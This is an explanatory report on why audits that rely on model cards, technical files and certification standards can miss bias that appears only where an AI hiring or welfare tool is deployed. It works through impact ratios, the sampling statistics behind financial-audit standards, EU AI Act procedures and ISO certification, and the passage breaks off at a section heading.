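# Limits of Documentation-Based Auditing for Detecting Deployment-Context Bias in AI

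## What documentation-based audits are and what bias in a deployment context means

An AI audit examines an AI system, and the organisation that builds or uses it, against a standard fixed in advance, such as a statute or a set of ethical guidelines. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes audits as systematic, independent and evidence-based. Among other things, auditors look for bias, meaning an unjustified difference in how groups of people, such as women and men, fare under the system.

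In a documentation-based audit, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from records about a system. The auditor reads what the developer wrote about the design, data and tests, and may interview the people who wrote it. The auditor runs few or no tests and sees little of how the system affected people once it was in use.

An AI system in use usually involves two organisations. The provider develops it or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it on people. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, shortlists job seekers with TalentClue, an outside vendor's recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the agency's shortlisting in *Applied and Filtered*, but the vendor did not share its matching rules, or any fairness tests it had run, with the agency or the audit team. Providers write most of the documents that auditors read, but deployers make the decisions about people, such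 as which applicants go forward and whose benefits stop.

### What the auditor reads

The best-known document is the model card, a short structured record of a model's intended use, test results and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* after researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face detection, criminal risk scoring and toxic comment detection. They noted that these errors had come to light only after the models were in use and the people affected reported them.

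A model card runs to one or two pages and has nine headings: basic facts about the model, intended use, factors, metrics, test data, training data, results for each group, ethical questions, and caveats and advice. Under intended use, the developer also names uses that are out of scope. Factors are the groups, instruments (such as a type of camera) and surroundings with which performance may vary. Under metrics, the developer gives the decision threshold, the score above which the model's answer counts as a "yes", and the reason for choosing it.

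One of the two sample cards in Mitchell and colleagues' model card proposal covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card rules out emotion detection as a use, breaks errors down by age and gender, and warns that the test photographs, all of public figures, had no labels for race or skin type. It shows that when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong much more often than it is for other groups. A buyer could act on this information about bias. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommend outside audits and user feedback alongside it.

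A datasheet is the matching document for a dataset. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its usual contents as the characteristics of the data, how the developer collected and processed them, and for what purpose. A system card is a longer report on a released system, including its safety and bias tests. The reason for documenting a whole system is that products contain filters, third-party software and a user interface as well as a model. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), which reviews 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies, points out that a component may behave differently once engineers have joined it to these other parts.

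These documents also record how people labelled the data, which legal and ethical reviews took place, and what the developer did to reduce a risk. Documentation is a better source for these facts than any test, because nobody can deduce them by examining the finished system and they are hard to reconstruct later. The same review distinguishes documentation from transparency, since a company's public releases may omit details that its internal files contain, and an outside auditor may see only the public releases.

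The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring and welfare tools, to keep technical documentation (records of design, data and tests). They must also run a risk management process and keep logs. For certain systems, such as biometric ones, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by an EU member state) checks the documentation. In 2026, legislators agreed to extend the deadline for high-risk systems to December 2027.

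An auditor may also receive the developer's full test reports, which a card only summarizes, and a risk assessment listing the harms the provider or deployer foresees and its measures against them. Interviews with people who work on the system fill gaps in these documents. An audit that includes interviews is still documentation-based, because it relies on what those people say about the system.

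### Queries, internals and outcomes

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort what an auditor can get into four kinds of access:

- Black-box access is permission to send the system inputs and look at its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access opens the whole system, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further.
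- Outside-the-box access is information about how people developed and deployed the system: code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the findings of internal tests.

Documents fall under outside-the-box access, which varies widely. An auditor learns much less from a model card than from full records of training and testing. According to Casper and colleagues' table of the techniques each kind of access permits, an auditor with only outside-the-box access can evaluate the developer's methods and data and design better tests, but cannot run a test set on the system.

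Outcome data are records of what a deployed system recommended or decided about real people. They do not fit neatly into the four kinds. "Deployment details" could stretch to cover them, but a description of how an agency uses a tool differs from a list of the people it turned away. The Barcelona audit relied on such a list, with about 497,000 entries. Each entry paired a candidate with a vacancy and gave the candidate's progress, declared sex and age. Outcome data can also be incomplete. In that file, 24% of the records lacked gender, and the agency did not systematically collect data on what employers did with its shortlists.

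Researchers dispute how much access an audit needs, and the answer seems to vary with the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access to the model when estimating a gap between groups.

### How auditors measure bias

Suppose an employer runs a screening system on 100 men and 100 women, and 40 people in each group are qualified for the job.

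| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Advanced by the system | 50 | 35 |
| Qualified applicants advanced | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 12 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system recommends or advances, here 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

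impact ratio for women = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so this result would need an explanation.

The false positive rate is the share of people who get a "yes" from the system among those who should get a "no". It is 12/60, or 20%, for men and 3/60, or 5%, for women, a difference of 15 percentage points. A false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, but in a system that flags welfare fraud it puts an honest claimant under investigation, so the group with the higher rate is worse off. Auditors also need more information to calculate the false positive rate than the impact ratio. Selection rates require only the outcomes and each person's group, while the false positive rate also requires knowing who was qualified, which employers seldom learn about the people they reject.

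The four-fifths rule is a rough screen. If a system advances 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is exactly 0.8; if it advances one woman fewer, the ratio drops to 0.6. Galdón-Clavell therefore reports the ratio with a test of statistical significance, and treats 0.8 as a benchmark with no legal force in the EU or Spain. Even in US law, the rule is only a first step. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that a court then asks whether the selection test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and after that whether the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

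The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which may soon lose some of their standing. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that no final rule had been issued, that final action was projected for November 2026, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

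### Bias that depends on the deployment

Suppose the provider had tested this screening system on a different pool of applicants before selling it, and the system had advanced 50 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women. The provider would have honestly reported an impact ratio of 0.92, although the ratio among the employer's applicants was 0.70.

This is deployment-context bias, an unjustified difference in how groups fare that appears in some deployment contexts but is absent or much smaller in tests before use. A deployment context is the circumstances in which a deployer uses a system, including the population, local settings, task, staff and period. Deciding whether a difference is unjustified takes judgement. If the job had required a licence that fewer of the women held, a lower ratio might have been defensible. In the example it is hard to defend, because the system advanced 95% of the qualified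 men and 80% of the qualified women.

*Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, describes bias in a deployment context as emergent bias. It distinguishes this from preexisting bias, which comes from society, and technical bias, which comes from design constraints. Emergent bias arises only once real people use a finished system, because knowledge, values or the population have changed, or because the users differ from the ones the designers had in mind. One of the paper's examples is the program that matches US medical graduates to hospital posts. It dated from the 1950s, when few women studied medicine. As more women did, more couples sought posts near each other, and a procedure designed for individual applicants put them at a disadvantage.

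Selbst and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning, where engineers value code they can reuse for different problems. The same classifier can predict loan default, reoffending or poor job performance. They use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of overlooking that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Even two court jurisdictions may differ enough in their local fairness concerns that a system does not transfer well between them. They see statistical methods for adapting a model to new data as only a limited help, because these methods treat a change of context purely as a shift in the distribution of features and labels.

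They also make the stronger claim that fairness is a property of social systems such as employment and criminal justice, so calling a tool fair in isolation is a category error. If that is right, no document about a tool could certify its fairness. The practical problem remains even if a reader rejects this claim, because it requires only that results differ from place to place.

The term "deployment bias" comes from Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. They list six sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. The last arises when the problem a model is meant to solve differs from the way people actually use it. They put this formally. Let f̂ be the trained model, x̂ a new case and z whatever else bears on the decision. The decision d is then

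d = h(f̂(x̂), z)

where h stands for the institution or person who turns a prediction into an act. A developer's tests measure f̂. Deployment bias enters when h does something other than pass the prediction along. This is narrower than deployment-context bias, which also covers a system that meets a new population. Suresh and Guttag file that under representation bias, with the example of data from Boston that may not represent Indianapolis.

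Much bias does not depend on where a model is deployed. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose hiring model, trained on human ratings of candidates, scores women lower. He collects more data on women, but this doesn't help because the ratings themselves are biased. Such a model would probably score women lower at any employer, and an auditor with the training data or an ordinary test could detect this before deployment.

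Commercial face analysis is a less obvious case. It performed much worse on darker-skinned women, and the public learned of the failure through the products' use. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks, so poor results on them had little effect on a product's overall score. A balanced benchmark would have exposed the problem before release. A bias discovered in use is therefore not necessarily caused by the deployment setting.

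The line between biases found in testing and biases found only in use shifts as testing improves, because a provider that tries more settings in advance leaves fewer biases to be discovered later. How far testing can reduce them is uncertain, though *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before deployment catch some classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical environments.

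### Five routes by which it arises

The people who use a deployed system may differ from those represented in its tests. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from India or Pakistan. A photo service using such a classifier would work less well for new users in South Asia than it had for its first American users.

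A deployer may also change a setting. The error rates on the smile detector's card are all for a threshold of 0.5. Raising it to 0.8 would change every group's error rates, not necessarily by the same amount. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital cards include a slider for viewing results at other thresholds. Changing a language model's prompt has a similar effect, but no slider can cover every prompt. Without changing the model, an employer who adds an instruction to prefer unbroken work histories could lower the selection rate of women who took parental leave.

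People also use AI systems in ways the designers did not intend. Developers build criminal risk assessment tools to predict whether a person will commit a future crime. Courts have used the scores to help determine the length of a sentence, a different question on which the tool's measured accuracy has little bearing. General-purpose models have no single intended use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that the same model can appear fair in one use and do harm in another, depending on whom it affects, how people make the decision and how they build the model into a larger system.

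Staff may act on a system's outputs unevenly. Selbst and colleagues consider a risk tool for pretrial release that comes with a guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if certain thresholds are used. A judge who follows the recommendations only sometimes in effect shifts the thresholds, which weakens the guarantee. If the judge overrides the tool more often in certain types of case, the guarantee may not hold at all, even though the tool works exactly as its developer described.

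Finally, disparities between groups can change over time. In Barcelona the gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An auditor who measured the gap in one of those years and assumed it was the same in the other would have been wrong.

### The question for the evidence

Two employers could buy the same screening system and have an impact ratio for women of 0.92 at one, as in the provider's test, and 0.70 at the other. The model card, the datasheet and the provider's technical file would be the same for both. An auditor who read only those documents would have to return the same verdict on both employers, and would be wrong about one of them.

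The auditor could do better if the record includes documents that differ between the employers, such as each one's threshold, prompt or instructions to staff, and those documents point to the bias. The auditor could also do better if the provider's general tests predict results in use well enough that cases like the second employer's are rare. Both conditions are matters of fact, and both bear on whether the record lets an auditor tell a biased deployment from an unbiased one.

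## The evidence and sampling rules that auditors of documents follow

Auditors who work from records take most of their rules from financial auditing, which has long had to decide how far to trust a company's own paperwork. The rules for AI are newer, and several borrow their structure from the financial ones. One of the two employers above had an impact ratio of 0.70, although the provider had honestly reported 0.92. An auditor who strictly followed the financial rules would not have caught the bias, but would have had good reason to withhold an opinion on that employer. The AI rules only partly adopt this practice of withholding an opinion.

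### What counts as good evidence

In most countries, auditors of company accounts follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national regulators reissue. The Irish edition of the standard on evidence, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), requires an auditor to have "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support an opinion. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, which consists of relevance (whether it bears on the claim) and reliability (whether the auditor can believe it). Auditors need more evidence when a claim is riskier and less when the evidence is better.

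US auditors of listed companies work under a parallel standard, *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It uses the same terms and specifies that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. Twenty model cards that all report results from one unrepresentative test set are therefore little better than one card.

ISA 500 also ranks evidence by reliability. The last column of this table applies the ranking to an audit for bias.

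| More reliable | Less reliable | Example in an audit for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside source | The organisation's own records | A university's test, against the provider's own |
| Internal records under effective controls | Internal records without them | A dated and signed test log, against an unsigned summary |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence obtained indirectly or by inference | A test the auditor runs, against the developer's account of one |
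| Written evidence | Oral evidence | Minutes of a design meeting, against a later recollection of it |
| Originals | Copies and conversions | The original log file, against a screenshot |

A model card ranks as middling evidence. It ranks above an interview because it is written, but below evidence that comes from outside the developer or that the auditor obtains directly. Its reliability also depends on the developer's controls over how it was produced, which are often weak. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers work on several projects at once and regard documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary. IAASA acknowledges that the ranking has exceptions, since an independent source may not know enough. For example, an employer that bought a screening tool is independent of the provider but may not know how women fare under it.

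Under ISA 500, interviews may produce evidence of a misstatement, but ordinarily they cannot show on their own that there is none. For example, an auditor learns much more from an engineer who admits that the bias tests left out part-time workers than from one who says they know of no problem.

When the evidence comes from the company itself, the auditor must also check that it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the purpose. The auditor can do some of this from documents alone, for example by recalculating the impact ratio of 0.92 from the provider's counts to check for arithmetic errors. Reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats the company's procedure, would require running the system.

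The requirement of sufficient detail matters more for bias in a deployment context. Under the PCAOB's standard, the relevance of evidence depends partly on when the audit procedure is performed and on how finely the information is broken down. An accurate ratio calculated across all of a provider's customers is still too coarse to support a claim about one of them, and an accurate ratio from 2024 is weak support for a claim about 2026.

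Missing information can also be evidence. ISA 500 gives the example of management refusing to provide a statement the auditor requested. By the same reasoning, when the recruitment vendor in Barcelona withheld its matching rules and any fairness tests, the auditors had a reason for caution but no measurement of bias.

The IAASB is revising the standard. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability, and comments are due by 15 December 2026. The final text should follow in the last quarter of 2027, according to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

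### The direction of a test

One passage in ISA 500 applies almost directly to bias in deployment. An auditor testing whether a company has overstated what it owes its suppliers can check that each recorded debt is real. That check is irrelevant when testing for understatement, because the records don't include the debts that the company left out. The auditor has to start instead with unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements or payments made after the end of the period.

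The first procedure resembles checking the results in a provider's bias report. It can reveal that the provider exaggerated how well the system did, for instance by reporting 0.92 when the counts give 0.82. To find bias that the report leaves out, an auditor has to work in the opposite direction, starting from something outside the report, such as complaints from rejected applicants or an employer's list of who applied and who went forward. An auditor who finds every number in the report correct has still not checked whether it leaves out bias.

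Under ISA 500, auditors also cannot use evidence for one claim as a substitute for evidence for another. For example, evidence that a company's inventory exists does not establish what it is worth. Similarly, evidence that the provider ran a bias test does not establish the test's result, and a good result in the test population does not establish a good result among a particular employer's applicants.

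### Sampling, and 59 records without a fault

An auditor can examine every item, pick out particular items, or draw a sample. Both standards suggest full examination where automation makes it cheap, which should suit AI systems that log their decisions in a uniform format, provided the auditor can get the logs. Under both standards, an auditor who picks particular items cannot project the results to the rest. For example, findings from the files on a provider's three largest customers apply only to those customers.

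The rules for drawing a sample are in ISA 530. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), defines a population as the entire set of data that the auditor samples and wishes to draw conclusions about. Every unit in the population must have a chance of selection, and the auditor must obtain evidence that the population is complete. If the auditor cannot check a selected item because its documents are missing, and no suitable alternative check exists, the item counts as a fault.

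How much can a clean sample show? Suppose an auditor draws n records at random from a large file and finds no fault in any of them. If 5% of the records in the file were faulty, each draw would have a 95% chance of coming up clean, and the chance that all n did so would be

0.95ⁿ

The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

If 5% of the records in a large file are faulty, the chance that a random sample contains no faulty records is 5.1% for 58 records and 4.8% for 59. So 59 records without a fault give 95% confidence that under 5% of the file is faulty. If the auditor finds one fault, the same assurance requires a total sample of 93 records with no second fault. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% requires 299 records without a fault. The size of a large file hardly affects these numbers, so a sample of 59 works about as well for a million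 records as for ten thousand.

This is a strong result for so little work, but it concerns the records in the file. The list from which an auditor draws is the sampling frame, and a setting with no record is not in the frame. Its chance of selection is zero whether the auditor draws 59 records or 59,000. Let m be the share of all decisions that left no record. The clean sample limits the fault rate among the recorded decisions to 5% and places no limit on the others, so the highest overall fault rate consistent with that limit is

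(1 − m) × 5% + m × 100%

If a fifth of the decisions left no record, this comes to 24%. Reading every record and finding no fault would lower it only to 20%.

Under ISA 530's rule on missing documents, a lost file counts as a fault only if the auditor knew to ask for it. Suppose a provider lists 40 employers and cannot find the paperwork for two. An auditor who selects either of those two must count a fault. But if ten more employers connected to the system through a reseller and were never listed, the sample will not include them. This is why auditors must test the population for completeness, which for an AI provider would mean comparing its list with an independent record of use, such as invoices or access logs.

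Even among the records available for sampling, a low overall fault rate can hide one bad setting. Suppose 25 employers have equal numbers of records in the file and every record from one of them is faulty. The overall rate is 4%, which is within the 5% limit, and a random sample of 59 misses that employer about 9% of the time (0.96⁵⁹). ISA 530 allows the auditor to divide the population into strata, groups of similar items, but the results from each stratum apply only to that stratum. To reach the same assurance for each employer, the auditor would need about 59 clean records from each, or 1,475 in total. If faults in a sample share a feature, such as location, the auditor may also extend the checks to every item with that feature. This can help with a concentrated problem only after some of its faults have been found.

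Auditors can find a missing approval or a wrongly copied score by reading a single record. Bias is a difference between groups, so checking records one at a time will not reveal it, however large the sample. At the employer with the ratio of 0.70, the record of every rejected woman could be complete, signed and accurate. The bias would appear only when someone sorted the records by sex and compared the rates.

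### How much an auditor vouches for

Auditors who check something other than past financial information, such as a company's emissions or its AI controls, can work under a general standard called ISAE 3000. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a reprint of the international text, describes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the reported bias figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states only whether anything they noticed suggests a material misstatement.

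In a limited-assurance report, an auditor can truthfully write "nothing came to our attention" after looking hard or after using procedures that could never have revealed the bias. A reader could easily mistake such a report for confirmation that the system is unbiased.

The standard also distinguishes attestation engagements from direct ones. In an attestation engagement, the auditor checks a measurement made by someone else, usually the company, while in a direct engagement the auditor makes the measurement. A documentation-based audit of bias will normally be an attestation engagement, because the provider has measured the impact ratio and the auditor gives an opinion on that figure.

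ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements, but it defines a misstatement as a departure from the proper measurement under the chosen criteria, so leaving out a deployment setting counts only if the criteria cover it. A provider that correctly reports one impact ratio on one test population has omitted nothing if the criteria require only that ratio, but its report is materially incomplete if they require a ratio for each deployer. Whoever writes the criteria therefore largely decides whether an assurance audit can fail a provider for omitting information about use. Raising the assurance from limited to reasonable would not change this.

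In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) adapt this model from financial auditing to AI. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an external auditor assesses an organisation against explicit criteria. As an example, they derive criteria for the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools. The audit is meant to assure outsiders that an organisation can govern its algorithms in ways that reduce harm. This assurance concerns the organisation, and a well-governed provider can still sell a system that treats women badly at one customer's site. Lam and colleagues also warn that financial auditing relies on safeguards for audit quality that are only beginning to emerge for AI.

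### Certificates for the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. An organisation that meets the standard can obtain a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether any particular system is fair.

The certification company LRQA tells clients in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* that its auditors evaluate how the client assesses and treats risks, review the design and documentation of the management system against the standard, talk to senior management and tour the site "if appropriate". A certificate lasts three years. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors return each year for a surveillance audit that takes a third of the initial time, often two to five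 days or more. It consists of document review and meetings with the people responsible, and the auditors often work from samples.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), governs the certifiers. Published in July 2025, it adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certification bodies. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of its clauses in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not carry out its certification clients' internal audits or advise them on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Every auditor must know AI, and the team as a whole must understand the client's technical area, which the certifier may define by technique (such as computer vision), by application (such as fraud detection) or by both.

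One clause requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of incidents with "serious negative effects on affected persons" back to the responsible part of the management system. This skill is useful for connecting harm in use to a failure of management, but it only works if there is a sign to trace. If a welfare office's system wrongly flags more claimants from one group and nobody compares the groups, the client's records may contain no incident.

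The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) circulated in January, contains a clause on how to sample sites when a client has several. It also has an annex on audit time, which refers to the number of people under the client's control who take part in AI life cycle processes. An employer that buys a provider's screening tool is a customer and would not ordinarily be one of the provider's sites. A provider with thirty engineers and two thousand customers might therefore receive a fairly short audit, unless the adjustments in the annex lengthen it, and the auditor would sample sites from the provider's own offices.

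### What the EU AI Act puts on file

The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires has its contents laid down in Annex IV. Much of it is relevant to bias. The provider must describe:

- the system's intended purpose and its instructions for deployers;
- the main design choices and assumptions, including those about the people on whom deployers will use the system;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
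- the tests, the test data and the measures of "potentially discriminatory impacts", with dated and signed test reports;
- the accuracy expected overall and for specific groups;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination;
- the measures for human oversight, the risk management system, changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after release.

This is far more than a model card contains, and an auditor could learn a good deal from it. If the assumptions cover only full-time office workers, for example, an auditor has reason to doubt the results for a warehouse. But the provider compiles the whole file, which includes its instructions to deployers and has no heading for the threshold, prompt or staff instructions a particular deployer chose.

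For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit and welfare, no outsider has to read the technical documentation before release. The provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. Article 43 assigns employment and welfare systems to this procedure, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating them. Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a provider may even conclude that a listed system is not high-risk.

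Biometric systems are the exception on that list. A provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards may choose internal control, but otherwise an outside body must assess the system under Annex VII. This is normally a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes its place. Annex VII gives the assessor access in stages:

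1. The assessor examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as the task requires, the assessor gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
3. The assessor may demand further evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the assessor must carry out adequate tests directly.
4. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the assessor may make a reasoned request for access to the model itself, including its parameters.

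The assessor starts with what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access and gets white-box access last. Annex VII involves more than a review of documents, because an assessor who distrusts the provider's bias tests has to run others. Each stage gives the assessor more access to the provider's system, but none gives access to the deployer. The assessor could ask for outcome data as "further evidence", but there will usually be little or none at the first assessment, which takes place before the system goes on the market.

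None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Evidence on how well the procedure detects bias will not be available until the duties apply.

### The draft standard on bias

The Act sets goals, and technical standards describe ways of meeting them. A provider that applies a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, which the European standards bodies opened for public comment in October 2026.

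According to Napolitano, who describes the draft in an opinion article, a provider would first identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would choose a measure of bias, justify the choice and set the tolerated error before testing. It would record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The provider bears the burden of proving, through testing, that the system is acceptable. This improves on the common practice of passing a system when a test finds no statistically significant difference, because under that practice a smaller test makes a pass more likely.

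The provider still has much freedom in choosing the measure. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in the first and 20 in the second. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups. It would recommend 40 + 5 = 45 people from the first group and 16 + 8 = 24 from the second. A provider that chose equal error rates as its measure would pass with a perfect score, but the impact ratio would be 24/45, or 0.53, far below four-fifths. At an employer where 50 people in each group were qualified, the same tool would recommend 45 from each, and the ratio would be 1. An auditor who checks the file against the measure the provider chose would approve the tool in either case, without having to ask which employer was using it.

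The draft's rule on scope may matter most for deployment-context bias. It would require tests of the data and of the system's output but only recommend tests of real-world outcomes, so a provider could comply fully without measuring how the system affected people in use. The draft may change before adoption, and this rule would be an obvious one to revise.

### How medical-device auditors sample files

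EU medical-device law has the most developed rules for sampling technical files. A manufacturer may have hundreds of devices, each with its own file. The notified body that certifies the manufacturer assesses the file of every class III device, the riskiest class, and of most class IIb implants. It may sample the files of the other devices in the middle classes, and MDCG 2019-13, guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains how.

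The body first sorts class IIa devices, the less risky of the two middle classes, into broad categories and class IIb devices into narrower "generic device groups" with a similar purpose or technology. Before it issues a certificate, it assesses the file of at least one representative device from each category or group. It chooses the devices based on how new the technology is, how similar the devices are in design and manufacture, what they are for and the results of earlier assessments. It must document its reasons, and it draws further samples during later surveillance.

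AI auditors could learn from this sampling rule. The sample covers every group, so a manufacturer cannot pass on its best product line alone. Riskier devices are grouped more finely, so auditors review more files where a mistake would do more harm. The rule is precise compared with surveillance visits for ISO/IEC 42001, where clients learn little more in advance than that auditors will use "a sampling approach".

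However, the rule samples types of device, and each device has one technical file no matter how many hospitals use it. An AI tool that reads skin images might work well in a Stockholm clinic and poorly in a Marseille clinic with a different mix of patients, but both clinics would fall under the same entry in the sampling frame. To sample them separately, the frame would have to list pairs of device and setting, and someone would have to keep a file on each pair. Manufacturers collect information from use under separate duties, but the sampling plan does not require such a list.

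### What audit cards would disclose

Readers of an audit report often cannot tell which of these rules the auditor followed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors disclose, in a format modelled on the model card, who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, they would also justify their methods and state the assumptions and limits of those methods. The proposal draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts.

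Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside bodies. They rated each report on six items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. Reports averaged highest on what the auditors evaluated (1.25) and how they evaluated it (1.15). The averages were 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only 7 of the 20 reports stated what access or resources the auditors had. Three gave details of how the auditors were selected, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these details tended to concern the people hired for comparison tests. There is little pressure to disclose more, since only 8 of 21 laws, norms and company policies called for disclosure about integrity and only 2 about access.

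These reports mostly concern the capabilities and safety of general models, so the figures cannot be applied directly to audits of hiring or welfare tools. The scores also measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could earn full marks for review by openly explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

Staufer and colleagues want auditors to state obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which a finding expires, such as substantial further training, a change in the system's components or a change in the deployment context. None of the 20 reports stated any. Such criteria would matter a great deal for bias in use. If an auditor wrote that a finding was "valid for applicants like those in the test, at a threshold of 0.5", an employer with other applicants or another threshold would know that the finding did not cover its case.

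## What design records can and cannot imply about use

Because impact ratios are calculated from selection rates, one model can produce different ratios at two employers, even if they use the same settings and every figure on the model card is true.

Let x stand for everything a system reads about an applicant, and f(x) for the chance that it recommends someone with those features. Let P(x | g, c) be the share of group g with features x in deployment context c. The group's selection rate there is

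S(g, c) = Σₓ P(x | g, c) · f(x)

This is an average of f over the group's members, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. Design records can describe f in great detail and P for the test population, but each employer's applicants have their own P, which the provider may never have seen.

### One model, two employers

Suppose a screening system sorts applicants by work history into a high band and a low band. It recommends 80% of the high band and 20% of the low band, whatever their group. In the provider's test, half of each group is in the high band, so the selection rate for both groups is

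0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

and the impact ratio is 1. An employer with similar applicants will get the same result. At a second employer, 60% of group A and 20% of group B are in the high band:

A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

B: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

impact ratio for B = 0.32 / 0.56 = 0.57

The model card is the same for both employers.

The system treats members of A and B alike when they are in the same band, so whether the second result counts as bias depends on whether the job needs what the high band measures. A provider that has never seen the job can argue only that work history matters in general.

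The records do imply a limit on how unequal selection rates can be in use. A selection rate is an average of f, so it must lie between 0.2 and 0.8 for any group at any employer, and the impact ratio can never fall below 0.25. That guarantee is too weak to be of much use. If f only ranged from 0.45 to 0.50, the ratio could not fall below 0.9 anywhere, and an auditor could clear the system from the records alone for every employer that left its settings unchanged. But such a system would hardly distinguish between applicants, so few employers would want it.

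A card that breaks results down by band would also help, because the auditor would then need only one more fact from the employer, the share of each group in the high band. If h is that share, the group's selection rate is 0.2 + 0.6h. With 60% of group A in the high band, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's reaches 0.8 only if at least 41% of group B are in that band too. If the card gives only the overall rates of 0.50 and 0.50, the auditor has no reason to ask for these shares.

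All this assumes that f stays fixed. If a deployer changes the threshold or prompt, f changes, and the provider's records then describe neither factor in the formula.

### Measures of fairness that carry over

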